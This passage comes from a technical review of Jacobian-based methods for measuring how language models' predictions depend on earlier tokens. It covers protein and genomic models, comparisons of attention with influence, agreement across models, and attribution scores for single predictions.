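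1. Put each of the 20 amino acids in turn at source $s$ and record how every logit at every target $t$ changes. With $f_{t,b}$ for the logit of amino acid $b$ at $t$, the entry for a substitution by $a$ is $J_{s,a;\,t,b} = f_{t,b}(x \text{ with } x_s = a) - f_{t,b}(x)$.
2. Subtract the means and make the result symmetric, so that each pair of positions has a single block.
3. Reduce each $20 \times 20$ block to its Frobenius norm, $m_{st}$.
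4. Subtract the background expected from the two positions' overall scores.

The last step, the average product correction, computes

$$c_{st} = m_{st} - \frac{\left(\sum_{t'} m_{st'}\right)\left(\sum_{s'} m_{s't}\right)}{\sum_{s',t'} m_{s't'}}.$$

Some positions have high scores with almost every other position. The correction removes this effect by subtracting an expected background from each pair's score, equal to the product of the two positions' average scores divided by the overall average. Suppose the overall average is 2. If a pair scores 3 and its positions average 3 and 2, the background is $3 \times 2/2 = 3$ and the corrected score is 0. If another pair scores 2 and its positions both average 1, the background is $1 \times 1/2 = 0.5$ and the corrected score is 1.5, so this pair ranks above the first despite its lower original score.

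Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 on 1,431 proteins of 200 to 600 residues. They counted two residues as a contact if their central carbon atoms were less than 10 ångströms apart, and considered only pairs separated by more than 24 positions along the chain. For each protein, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs and calculated the fraction that were real contacts:

| Method | Average precision |
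|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to related proteins | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | 0.80 |
| Contact predictor trained on known structures | 0.87 |

The linear model gives each logit as a sum of pairwise terms, one for each other position. Applying the categorical Jacobian to this model returns exactly those terms, so the two methods are directly comparable. The correlation between their pairwise weights increased with the size of ESM-2 and levelled off between 150 million and 3 billion parameters.

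### Evidence for memorized motifs

Zhang and colleagues then investigated how ESM-2 makes its predictions. They used the contact predictor trained on known structures because the categorical Jacobian was too slow for a large experiment. They hid all of a protein except two interacting segments of 11 residues, then gradually revealed the residues next to them.

For segments whose centres were 15 residues apart, half of the contacts returned once about 16 neighbouring residues were visible on each side. For segments more than 100 residues apart, this took 30 residues on each side. Revealing neighbours was two and a half to three times as effective as revealing random residues. Contacts often returned abruptly. In the starch-binding protein SusD, the predicted contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbours visible on each side and fully present with 14.

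They concluded that ESM-2 recognizes short sequence motifs and retrieves stored statistics about which motifs touch. In support of this view, when they gave structure predictors 18 protein variants that lacked part of the usual fold, the predictors generally returned the corresponding fragment of the complete protein, even where this left water-repelling residues exposed. The experiments don't rule out that the model also stores complete folds.

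Memorization also makes accuracy dependent on the training data. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) applied the categorical Jacobian to a 650-million-parameter ESM-2, with a stricter definition of a contact. Precision was 0.733 on 200 of the original proteins but 0.369 on 29 newer proteins without close matches in a large sequence database. The newer proteins may also be harder, so the 36-percentage-point difference is an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data. Averaging ten attention heads gave a precision of 0.459 on the same 29 proteins.

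Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether ESM-2 still predicts the same contacts when the amino acids are renamed consistently in every sequence, for example by changing every A to L and every L to K. Renaming preserves all the statistical relationships between positions, so a linear model fitted to the renamed sequences predicts the same contacts. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 kept only 1.5 percent of its predicted contacts, averaged over nine proteins, when all 20 letters changed. It kept 65.5 percent when letters changed only within groups of chemically similar amino acids.

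The number of changed positions doesn't explain the difference. In the protein cytochrome c, renaming within groups changed 76 of 104 positions, and the model kept 70 percent of its contacts. With random substitutions at the same 76 positions, it kept 1.3 percent.

Batra and Keluskar conclude that contact accuracy can't prove that a model computes contacts from the statistics of related sequences. Their comparison isn't quite even, because they refitted the linear model to the renamed sequences but didn't retrain ESM-2. A model that had stored correct statistics for the usual letters would also fail the test. The result therefore fits the account of memorized motifs and shows that the predicted dependencies rely on familiar sequences.

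### Nucleotide dependency maps

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, applied a similar method to 14 models of DNA and RNA. These molecules are chains of nucleotides, each with one of four letters. The dependency of target $t$ on source $s$ is

$$e_{st} = \max_{a \ne x_s,\; b} \left| \log_2 \frac{\operatorname{odds}(x_t = b \mid x_s \to a)}{\operatorname{odds}(x_t = b \mid x)} \right|,$$

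where $a$ is one of the three alternative letters at the source, $b$ is any of the four letters at the target, and the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If a substitution raises a letter's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the odds rise from 1 to 9 and the score is 3.2. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 gives 3.3, although the probability barely changes. The score therefore still registers changes in predictions that are already nearly certain.

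RNA folds back on itself and forms pairs between matching letters. These pairs appear as diagonal lines in the maps. In 172 yeast transfer RNAs, the scores identified the paired letters almost perfectly. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also computed maps with RiNALMo, an RNA model, for 3,865 known structures. For most RNA families, a true pair scored higher than a random non-pair more than 90 percent of the time. They also used the maps to find four previously unreported structures in the bacterium *E. coli*, which chemical experiments supported.

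They also averaged each source's scores over all targets, which is similar to measuring a source token's total influence. In nine human promoters (DNA regions that control when a gene is active), this average correlated with the measured effects of 8,635 mutations on gene activity. It did about as well as Borzoi, a model trained on gene-activity data.

The maps also show how redundancy can hide a dependency. DNA models predict long runs of A or T as confidently as the binding sites of regulatory proteins, but dependencies within the runs are much weaker. Changing one letter in a run leaves many others to indicate the pattern, whereas one change in a binding site can destroy its function. A small score for each letter therefore doesn't mean the run as a whole has little influence.

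In a model trained on fungal DNA, dependency fell by about 78 percent with each tenfold increase in distance. This corresponds to an exponent of $-\log_{10} 0.22 \approx 0.66$, close to the upper end of the range for natural text. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the data, models and scores all differ. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also found that dependencies were stronger than this trend predicts at multiples of three letters, the length of the units that code for amino acids, and at about 164 letters, the spacing of the protein spools around which yeast DNA winds. Measuring deviations from the average decay could also reveal structure in English text, such as links between sentences or paragraphs.

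Some patterns come from the models themselves. Nucleotide Transformer models predict blocks of six letters at a time, which creates artificial $6 \times 6$ squares along the diagonal of the map. Evo, a causal model, produces artefacts at the start of a transfer RNA, probably because it can't recognize the molecule until it has read part of it. Models trained only on human DNA learned almost nothing of the structure of human transfer RNAs, while models trained on many species learned at least some of it.

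Later work extends the method, with mixed results. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports dependencies among binding sites, coding regions and splice sites in a newer DNA model. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* finds the categorical Jacobian noisy in RNA models and gets a clearer signal by perturbing embeddings.

### Relevance to English text

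The biological tests show that a transformer trained only to predict tokens can develop sensitivities that match real dependencies, even between distant positions. They don't validate the figures for English.

The protein test covers only the strongest pairs. A protein of 300 residues has 37,950 pairs separated by more than 24 positions, and the precision score is computed on the top 150, or 0.4 percent. In the English measurements, distant text's large share comes from many weak dependencies, and the protein test provides no evidence about weak pairs.

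Most of the successful models also read in both directions. Thorstenson adapted the categorical Jacobian to models without a suitable output layer by measuring changes in the final hidden states instead of the logits. On the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, this gave almost the same precision as using the logits, 0.732 against 0.733. On ProGen2-xlarge, a causal protein model with about 6.4 billion parameters, precision was 0.056, and on a smaller version it was 0.013. Two causal models are too few to show whether the causal mask is responsible for the low precision. But English language models usually have this mask too, so a good result on ESM-2 doesn't guarantee that the method works on them.

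*From Sentences to Sequences* (2025) notes that grammatical links in natural language usually become less likely with distance, whereas residues far apart in a protein sequence often interact. A method that finds distant contacts in proteins could still struggle to distinguish a meaningful link between neighbouring words from the general influence of nearby text.

English texts annotated with some dependencies, such as the noun a pronoun refers to, allow a partial test. A study could correct each score for the source's and target's general sensitivity and for lag, then check whether the marked noun scores higher than other nouns at the same distance. The test would cover only annotated relationships, and a model may usefully rely on others.

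### Full substitution and derivatives

Let $e$ be the embedding of the original token at source $s$ and $e'$ that of its replacement. The exact change at the target is

$$y_t(e') - y_t(e) = \left[\int_0^1 J_{ts}\big(e + u(e'-e)\big)\,du\right](e'-e).$$

The expression in brackets is the average Jacobian block along the straight line between the two embeddings. A derivative uses only the block at the starting point, which equals the average if the block is constant along that line.

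The change predicted by the Jacobian and the actual change from replacing a token can differ greatly when the response has a threshold. Suppose the output is $1/(1+e^{5-10u})$, where $u$ runs from 0 at the original token to 1 at the replacement. The slope at the start predicts a change of 0.07, but the actual change is 0.99. The abrupt return of contacts in SusD suggests that real models can behave similarly, although that experiment revealed hidden residues rather than replacing visible ones.

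Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of step size. They represented each residue as a vector with a one for its amino acid and zeros elsewhere, then changed the vector by steps of different sizes. Small steps barely affected ESM-2's output. Contact accuracy increased with step size and was highest when they replaced the amino acid entirely. In a linear model, every step size would have given the same accuracy.

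Tomaz da Silva and colleagues similarly found that substitutions predicted paired letters in transfer RNAs better than either gradients or replacing the source with a mask symbol. This advantage may not hold for every model, because the REDIAL method gets a clearer signal from perturbed embeddings in RNA models. But it is a reason to be cautious about the English figures, which all come from derivatives.

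Substitution tests only real tokens, but trying every replacement is impractical for English because the vocabulary is so large. Testing a protein of 300 residues takes 5,701 forward passes, one for the original and 19 for each position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, testing a text of 100 tokens would take about 12.8 million. A study of English therefore has to choose a few replacements for each token, and the result depends on the choice. Replacing "Paris" with "London" tests whether the model uses the identity of the city, while replacing it with "the" also breaks the grammar of the sentence.

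## Comparisons: Jacobians against attention and across models

A transformer computes its attention weights in every forward pass, whereas Jacobian blocks need extra backward passes. Using attention instead would therefore save computation if it showed the same dependencies. In a single head, each block below the diagonal is proportional to the attention weight. But the other factors in the block vary between sources, and a deep model combines many heads and paths.

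### Identifiability and token mixing in BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. For one target, the output is the weighted sum $\sum_s a_{ts} W_O v_s$. The vectors $W_O v_s$ span at most $d_h$ dimensions, because each value vector has $d_h$ coordinates. A change in the weights that leaves the output unchanged must therefore satisfy at most $d_h$ independent equations, plus one that keeps the weights summing to one. With $n$ sources, at least $n - d_h - 1$ independent directions of change remain. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid set of weights. In Llama-3 8B, where $d_h = 128$, the weights of a target at position 1,000 could change in at least 871 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

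*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that attention weights can't vary freely, because the model computes them from queries and keys. With the keys fixed, the scores for one target vary in only as many dimensions as the query has, so the model may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights.

The ambiguity also concerns only the output at a single input. Suppose two sources have the same value vector. Weights of 0.4 and 0.1 then give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.4. But if the first source's value changes slightly, the output changes by 0.4 times that amount in the first case and 0.1 times that amount in the second. Derivatives can therefore distinguish between sets of weights that give the same output.

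Brunner and colleagues used derivatives to trace how tokens mix in BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. After each layer, they computed every input token's share of the influence on a hidden vector, as in the previous section. Their data were 408 examples averaging 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token had a larger share |
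|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An equal split over 58 tokens would give each 1.7 percent, so the original token still stands out at the end. The nearest neighbours contributed most of the context at every depth, although distant tokens contributed a larger share in later layers. A learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search could still identify 93 percent of the input tokens from the last layer's vectors. But an attention weight in a late layer connects two mixtures of tokens, so reading it as a link between two words can be misleading.

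Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for this mixing with attention rollout. Rollout averages the attention heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers, which gives the same kind of product as in the infinite-depth bound. In a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the rank correlation with input gradients was 0.46 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.54 for rollout. In a compressed version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout favours early tokens in models with a causal mask.

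### Marginal influence and marginal attention

Maiorca and colleagues compare totals for each source token. The marginal influence of a source is the share $j_s$ defined in the first section, the summed norms of all blocks that leave the source divided by the total for the text. The marginal attention of a source is

$$m_s = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_h \sum_{t \ge s} a^{(h)}_{ts}\, \big\|W^{(h)}_O v^{(h)}_s\big\|,$$

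where $h$ runs over the heads of all layers and $Z$ makes the values sum to one. It requires only a forward pass.

The factor $\|W_O v_s\|$ is the length of the vector the head would write if it gave the source all its attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had already proposed multiplying attention by this length, because the weight alone doesn't reflect what the head copies. A source with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, less than the 0.2 from a source with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 2. The correction matters most for attention sinks.

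A single layer with fixed attention weights shows why marginal attention should approximate marginal influence. Its Jacobian block from $s$ to $t$ is $\sum_h a^{(h)}_{ts} W^{(h)}_O W^{(h)}_V$. Multiplying one head's part by the source vector $x_s$ gives a vector of length $a^{(h)}_{ts}\|W^{(h)}_O v^{(h)}_s\|$, which is the term in the formula for $m_s$. So marginal attention sums the lengths of the heads' separate effects along $x_s$, while marginal influence takes the norm of their combined effect over all input directions.

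The two can differ if heads cancel. When two heads contribute blocks of norm 3, the sum of the norms is 6, but the norm of the sum is 6 if the blocks are aligned, 4.24 if they are orthogonal and 0 if they are opposite. Maiorca and colleagues measured the norm of the combined value blocks relative to what orthogonal heads would give:

| Model | Ratio to orthogonal heads | Rank correlation over sources |
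|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.915 | 0.978 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.834 | 0.960 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.974 | 0.979 |

Systematic cancellation is therefore modest, at most 17 percent. Even if the heads' contributions were orthogonal, the sum of their norms would not have to be proportional to the norm of their sum. If one source has a single contribution of norm 4 and another has four orthogonal contributions of norm 1, both have a sum of norms of 4, but the norms of their sums are 4 and 2. The last column of the table compares how the two totals rank the sources, and the rankings are almost identical.

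With several layers, the end-to-end block also includes paths that use attention more than once, which marginal attention leaves out. Maiorca and colleagues give two heuristic arguments that these paths may matter little. First, random orientation between heads weakens them, as described in the previous section. Second, if the paths spread attention evenly, they add about the same amount to every source. A causal mask prevents a perfectly even spread, but the resulting distortion probably depends mainly on position, and their comparisons remove the effect of position.

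### How well attention tracks influence

Maiorca and colleagues ran the direct test on 85 documents using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They estimated the block norms with random probes at a sample of target positions. They then assigned each token's score to the characters it covers, converted the scores to ranks, and subtracted the average for each of 50 bins of relative position. The rank correlation between marginal attention and marginal influence averaged 0.635, and it fell to 0.534 without the value lengths. It was 0.022 when the two profiles came from different documents, so the agreement comes from the particular text rather than a shape that all profiles share.

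A correlation of 0.635 means that one ranking accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the other. The head-cancellation check suggests that cancellation explains little of the remaining 60 percent. Other possible sources are the score pathway, the feed-forward networks, longer paths, and noise from the probes and the sampled targets. No published experiment has measured how much each contributes. Because the comparison removes position, it cannot show whether attention reflects the right balance between early and recent tokens.

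The test compares totals per source, and two sets of weights can have the same totals but link different tokens. Suppose attention gives sources 1 and 2 weights of 0.4 and 0.1 for target 3, and 0.1 and 0.4 for target 4. If the true influences are 0.1 and 0.4 for target 3, and 0.4 and 0.1 for target 4, each source still has a total of 0.5 in both measures, even though attention gives more weight to the less influential source for both targets.

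Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that attention is less dependable for particular outputs. They removed parts of a prompt and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. Attention averaged over all heads predicted these changes poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They then learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 training examples, with 32 removals per example. Attention weighted by these coefficients predicted the changes about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new text.

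It also consistently beat a gradient baseline that sums the sizes of the derivatives of the answer's log-probability. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about individual sources, but averaging the heads equally hides much of it. The gradient's lower score doesn't show that it measures local sensitivity badly, because removing a token is a large change.

### Agreement between models

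Maiorca and colleagues tested whether different models depend on the same tokens when given the same text. For 16 transformers from six families, they estimated marginal influence from the gradient of the next token's log-probability on 100 documents. They then compared each model's profile with the average profile of the other models, again after removing the effect of position. They also compared marginal attention across 67 models on 850 documents.

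| Profile | Models | Correlation with the other models' average | Correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, next-token gradient | 16 | 0.772 | 0.630 |
| Attention, without value lengths | 16 | 0.861 | 0.765 |
| Attention, with value lengths | 67 | 0.867 | 0.761 |

For profiles from different documents, all of these correlations were below 0.04. The figures in the third column are higher because averaging over models removes each model's peculiarities. Part of the agreement in influence comes from similarity between models of the same family. When the average excluded models from the same family, the correlation fell from 0.772 to 0.677.

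In the larger comparison, two models from different laboratories, with different training data and tokenizers, still had a correlation of 0.755. A base model and its instruction-tuned version had a correlation of 0.968. Ten training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed each had a correlation of 0.942 with the average of the other nine, which gives a rough ceiling for agreement between models. Punctuation does not explain the agreement, because removing punctuation and spaces raised it slightly.

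By contrast, the totals for each head are consistent within a model but much less consistent between architectures. The share of marginal attention that goes through each part of the network had a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents within one model, but only 0.37 between models with different architectures. So the same tokens in a text matter across models, but marginal attention is distributed differently among each model's layers and heads.

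Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found similarities across models in whole attention maps, which keep a value for each pair of positions. They split attention rollout by the number of attention steps in each path. The first-order map is the average over all heads and layers, and the higher orders cover longer paths. They trained an image classifier to recognize a text from the maps of some models and tested it on the maps of another. For Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy was 53 percent with first-order maps, 77 percent with third-order maps and 28 percent with the full rollout. The full rollout concentrates on attention sinks, so its maps look alike for different texts. This fits the theoretical result that very long paths lead to the first token regardless of the text's meaning.

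### Similar predictions imply similar influence

Maiorca and colleagues also proved a theorem, their Theorem 1, that gives one reason for the agreement. If two sufficiently smooth models give nearly the same logits, and continue to do so when any one input embedding moves slightly, their marginal influence profiles must be close. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Jacobian blocks change gradually. When an embedding moves by a distance $r$, no block changes by more than $Mr$.
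2. Every prediction depends to at least some minimum degree, set by a constant $c$, on the last token the model has read.
3. Dependence on earlier tokens fades with distance, within a limit $\psi(k)$ on the influence from lag $k$ and beyond that does not grow with the length of the text.

The proof first compares individual blocks. Let the logits of the two models differ by at most $\delta$, and move one source embedding by a distance $r$ in the direction $u$. Each model's logits change by $rJ_{ts}u$, with an error of at most $\tfrac12 Mr^2$. Since the logits were close before the move and are still close after it,

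$$r\,\|(J_{ts} - J'_{ts})u\| \le 2\delta + Mr^2.$$

Dividing by $r$ leaves the bound $2\delta/r + Mr$, which is large for both very short and long steps. It is smallest at $r = \sqrt{2\delta/M}$, where it equals $\eta = 2\sqrt{2M\delta}$, if the assumptions hold over a step that long. The Frobenius norm of the difference between the blocks is then at most $\sqrt d\,\eta$.

The second part adds up these differences for lags shorter than $k$ and uses the third assumption for all longer ones. The second assumption keeps the total influence, by which the shares are divided, away from zero. The result is

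$$\sum_s |j_s - j'_s| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt c}\, \min_k \big[k\eta + 2\psi(k)\big].$$

The left side can never exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when the right side is below 2. If $M = c = 1$ and $\psi(k) = 1/k$, the logits must agree to within about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to guarantee a difference of at most 0.2, meaning that no more than a tenth of the influence falls on different tokens. With the same values and a logit difference of 0.01, the right side is about 3 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is best understood as a statement about the limit of very close models.

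Closeness in probability is also a weaker condition than closeness in logits. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the word adds almost nothing to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence and yet very different internal representations. In the paper's construction, the vectors that produce the logits grow longer and longer, so both models become certain of the same answer while their logits for the other answers move apart. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the construction violates its condition on the logits. The theorem also concerns only how sensitive outputs are to inputs, not whether two models represent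 a text in the same way internally.

The theorem treats both models as functions of the same input embeddings. Real models have separate embedding tables, often with vectors of different lengths, so a small change to one model's embeddings has no obvious counterpart in the other's. Training adjusts predictions only at the embeddings of actual tokens, so it does not directly make models agree at points between them.

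### Evidence from 26 pairs of models

To test the predicted relationship, Maiorca and colleagues formed 26 pairs of models, each pair sharing a tokenizer: 15 Pythia pairs, 10 Qwen2.5 pairs and one SmolLM2 pair. They measured the average distance between the two models' logits on 100 documents, after subtracting the mean logit. The rank correlation between this distance and the agreement in marginal influence was $-0.88$. Models with closer predictions had more similar influence profiles, as the theorem suggests. Agreement in marginal attention also fell with distance within each tokenizer group, but not across the pooled groups.

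The relationship is strong, but the 26 pairs are not independent, because they all come from the same 13 models. Two models of similar size in one family may also have similar predictions and similar influence without either similarity causing the other. The estimator could also add to the correlation. The direction of the next-token gradient depends on the model's predictions, so the estimator projects the blocks of models with similar predictions along similar directions. Their profiles may therefore agree more than their full block norms do. Repeating the test with random probes would remove this effect.

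The earlier measurements of how fast blocks change, the current token's share and decay with lag also serve as checks on the three assumptions. Maiorca and colleagues state that these checks do not establish the uniform limits the theorem requires, and they don't use the measurements to calculate its bound. They measured the distance between logits only on real texts, not under the small changes to embeddings that the theorem covers.

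The theorem doesn't extend to attention, so inferring similar attention from similar influence relies on the measured correlation between the two. Attention is more similar across models than influence is, possibly because the gradient is a noisier measure. It follows one direction per target, whereas marginal attention averages over hundreds of heads.

### Models without attention

Mamba and RWKV-4 have no softmax attention, so any agreement with transformers must come from something else. Maiorca and colleagues used random probes to estimate marginal influence in four Mamba models, with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two RWKV-4 models. They compared each influence profile with the average marginal attention of the transformers on the same 100 documents. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47 for the Mamba models and 0.50 for the influence profile of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The 0.50 is lower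 than the 0.635 above because this comparison uses attention averaged over many models, leaves out value lengths, and includes artificial text such as random strings. All the Mamba and RWKV-4 profiles correlated far more strongly with the transformers' attention than a profile based on position alone did.

The result shows that a model without softmax attention can depend on roughly the same tokens as a transformer. But the experiment used only one reference transformer, and the average includes that transformer's own attention, which slightly favours the transformer. The experiment also doesn't test Theorem 1, because Maiorca and colleagues did not measure how close these models' predictions are to the transformers' predictions.

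The architectures are also less different than "without attention" suggests. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrites Mamba's central operation as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. For one channel, the weight of source $s$ at target $t$ is

$$\alpha_{ts} = C_t \Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} A_k\Big) B_s,$$

where $B_s$ controls what the source writes into memory, each $A_k$ controls how much of the memory survives a step, and $C_t$ controls what the target reads. If 90 percent survives each step, 35 percent is left after ten. The model computes all three quantities from the text, so it can preserve a name and discard a filler word. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended this description to the rest of the Mamba layer and to RWKV. All of these models can therefore adjust what they carry forward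 to the content of the text, even though only transformers do it with a softmax over queries and keys.

The shared profile thus seems to depend more on what models learn about text than on any particular way of mixing tokens. Architecture alone doesn't produce it, since Pythia-410M showed almost no agreement with other models before training. Some of the agreement remains even when the text has no meaning. Among the Pythia models, agreement in marginal attention was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 when Maiorca and colleagues shuffled the words, and 0.60 on random tokens. The texts differed in length, so the exact differences are uncertain, but models with the same tokenizer apparently learn to give some tokens more weight wherever they occur. The models also share an objective, next-token prediction, and learn from similar text. Separating these causes would require models trained on the same text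 with different objectives, or on very different text with the same objective.

### Word properties that predict the shared profile

Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the average attention profile from the text itself. They used 550 documents of English prose and five groups of word properties:

- grammatical role, such as part of speech and depth in the sentence's parse tree
- surface form, such as length, capital letters and punctuation
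- local predictability, measured by how surprising the word and the next token are
- word frequency
- position in the document

They fitted a linear model to some documents and tested it on others. Of the feature groups, grammatical role predicted best on its own, followed by surface form, local predictability and frequency. Position predicted nothing, as expected, because its effect had already been removed from the profile. Leaving out grammatical role or local predictability reduced accuracy the most. Leaving out surface form or frequency made little difference, so they mostly duplicate information in the other groups.

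All five groups of properties together reached a correlation of 0.52 with the average profile, while a single model's attention reached 0.88. These correlations correspond to 27 and 77 percent of the variation in ranks. The properties therefore don't account for most of what the models have in common, at least when combined linearly. Some of the rest may depend on relations between distant words. For example, a name that returns three paragraphs later can matter more than one that never returns, even if both have the same grammatical role and are equally surprising.

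Grammar may also be easier to detect in pairs of tokens than in totals. Liang and colleagues successfully trained a separate model to predict the grammatical links between words from attention maps alone. Summing over targets removes the information about which word attends to which, so the modest result for totals doesn't imply that the dependencies have little to do with grammar.

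## Case studies: tracing single predictions to earlier tokens

Researchers trace a single prediction to earlier tokens by fixing the target position and comparing the blocks in its row of the Jacobian grid. Marginal profiles can't be used for this because they sum each source's influence over all targets. Liu and colleagues score each source by how sensitive the prediction is to it. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, instead rewrites the output as an exact sum with one term for each source token.

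### Three scores for one prediction

In the projected score $\|v^\top J_{ts}\|$, the direction $v$ determines which aspect of the prediction the score measures. Liu and colleagues use three directions in the space of the final hidden state $y_t$:

| Score | Direction $v$ | Sensitivity of |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | unembedding row of a chosen word | that word's logit |
| Fisher Scope | leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix | the whole predicted distribution |
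| Temperature Scope | $y_t$ divided by its length | the model's confidence |

Semantic Scope measures a logit, not a probability, so it registers even a shift common to all logits. The score is also unsigned, so a source that lowers the logit can score as high as one that raises it.

Fisher Scope starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after a perturbation. This divergence is zero without a perturbation and never negative, so its gradient at the starting point is zero for every source. The first term that can distinguish between sources is quadratic. For a small change $\epsilon$ in the source embedding,

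$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \epsilon^\top J_{ts}^\top F J_{ts}\, \epsilon, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W,$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, each with a probability of 0.5. Raising one logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125, and raising it by 0.2 gives four times as much. If the first word already has a probability of 0.99, a shift of 0.1 gives only 0.00005.

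Averaged over random directions of $\epsilon$, this gives the Fisher-weighted size of the block from the first section, up to a constant factor. It splits into one term per eigenvector:

$$\operatorname{tr}(J_{ts}^\top F J_{ts}) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \|u_i^\top J_{ts}\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $F$. Fisher Scope keeps only $u_1$, so it needs a single backward pass. On Llama 3.2 1B, the first eigenvalue made up about 37 percent of the sum of all eigenvalues, and the first ten made up 65 percent. Using 256 directions instead of one nevertheless improved the results of token-removal tests only slightly.

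Temperature Scope uses the length of $y_t$ to measure confidence. Lengthening $y_t$ without changing its direction multiplies all logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution more sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues prove that for a bell-shaped forecast over numbers, the variance is inversely proportional to this length. For ordinary text, a longer vector gives lower entropy, meaning the prediction is less spread out.

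Both results hold only if the direction of $y_t$ stays fixed. A real perturbation also changes the direction, which alone can make the prediction more or less certain. In Llama models, the last normalization gives every vector the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The length of $y_t$ varies only because these gains differ, so Temperature Scope captures only part of what determines confidence.

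### The example predictions

In a prompt written like a chatbot's instructions, Llama 3.2 1B's logit for "truthful" was most sensitive to the word "deceive", and its logit for "nice" was most sensitive to "argue". In another example, "liberal" depended most on "Columbia", and "conservative" on "the South". Liu and colleagues present the "liberal" and "conservative" example as a sign of possible political bias.

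The translation example applies Fisher Scope to lines from Dante's *Inferno*. The prediction of "world" depended mainly on the Italian "mondo". For a phrase without a word-for-word equivalent, the model's prediction of how the translation would begin was uncertain, and the influence was spread over several Italian words. Fisher Scope suits this case because no single English word is the right target. The model used for these examples is Llama 3.2 1B according to the paper's text, but the 3B version according to the figure caption.

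The numerical examples are series of two-digit numbers separated by commas. One comes from the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model whose values follow similar patterns without repeating exactly. Temperature Scope was highest for earlier stretches that resembled the values just before the forecast. This fits the hypothesis that language models continue such a series by finding a similar stretch and copying what followed it.

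In Brownian motion, a random walk, recent values had the most influence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model ignores early values because the walk has since moved far from them. When they added a steady drift to a Lorenz series, early values lost influence there too. But an ideal forecaster of a random walk would centre its forecast on the latest value and estimate the spread from all the steps so far, including the early ones. Temperature Scope is meant to measure that spread, so the greater influence of recent values could reflect a limitation of the model, or the score could be measuring something else.

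Each claim rests on very few examples:

| Claim | Examples |
|---|---|
| "truthful" depends on "deceive", "nice" on "argue" | 1 prompt |
| "liberal" depends on "Columbia", "conservative" on "the South" | 1 prompt |
| Translated words depend on their source words or phrases | 2 passages of Dante, 1 simpler text |
| Forecasts of chaotic series depend on similar earlier stretches | 2 Lorenz series, 1 series from another chaotic system |
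| Forecasts of Brownian motion depend on recent values | 4 series |

These examples can't show how often a pattern occurs. The claim about chaotic series would be easy to quantify by generating thousands of series and correlating each stretch's influence with its similarity to the latest values.

On one Lorenz series, Liu and colleagues compared all three scores and preferred Temperature Scope, partly because Fisher Scope gave weaker signals for early values, which they argue help the model infer the rule behind the series. If researchers choose a score because its map fits the strategy they expect, the map is weak evidence that the model uses that strategy.

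### An exact sum over source tokens

Golden's method holds three quantities at the values they took in the forward pass:

- the attention weights, so that each head becomes a fixed weighted sum of value vectors
- the factor by which each normalization divides its input
- the gates in the feed-forward networks, which multiply the other part of each hidden unit's input

Everything that remains is linear in the embeddings. As long as the linear layers add no constant offsets, differentiating this frozen model gives one detached Jacobian $D_{ts}$ per source, and

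$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} D_{ts}\, x_s.$$

Multiplying each term by a word's unembedding row splits that word's logit into one signed contribution per source token.

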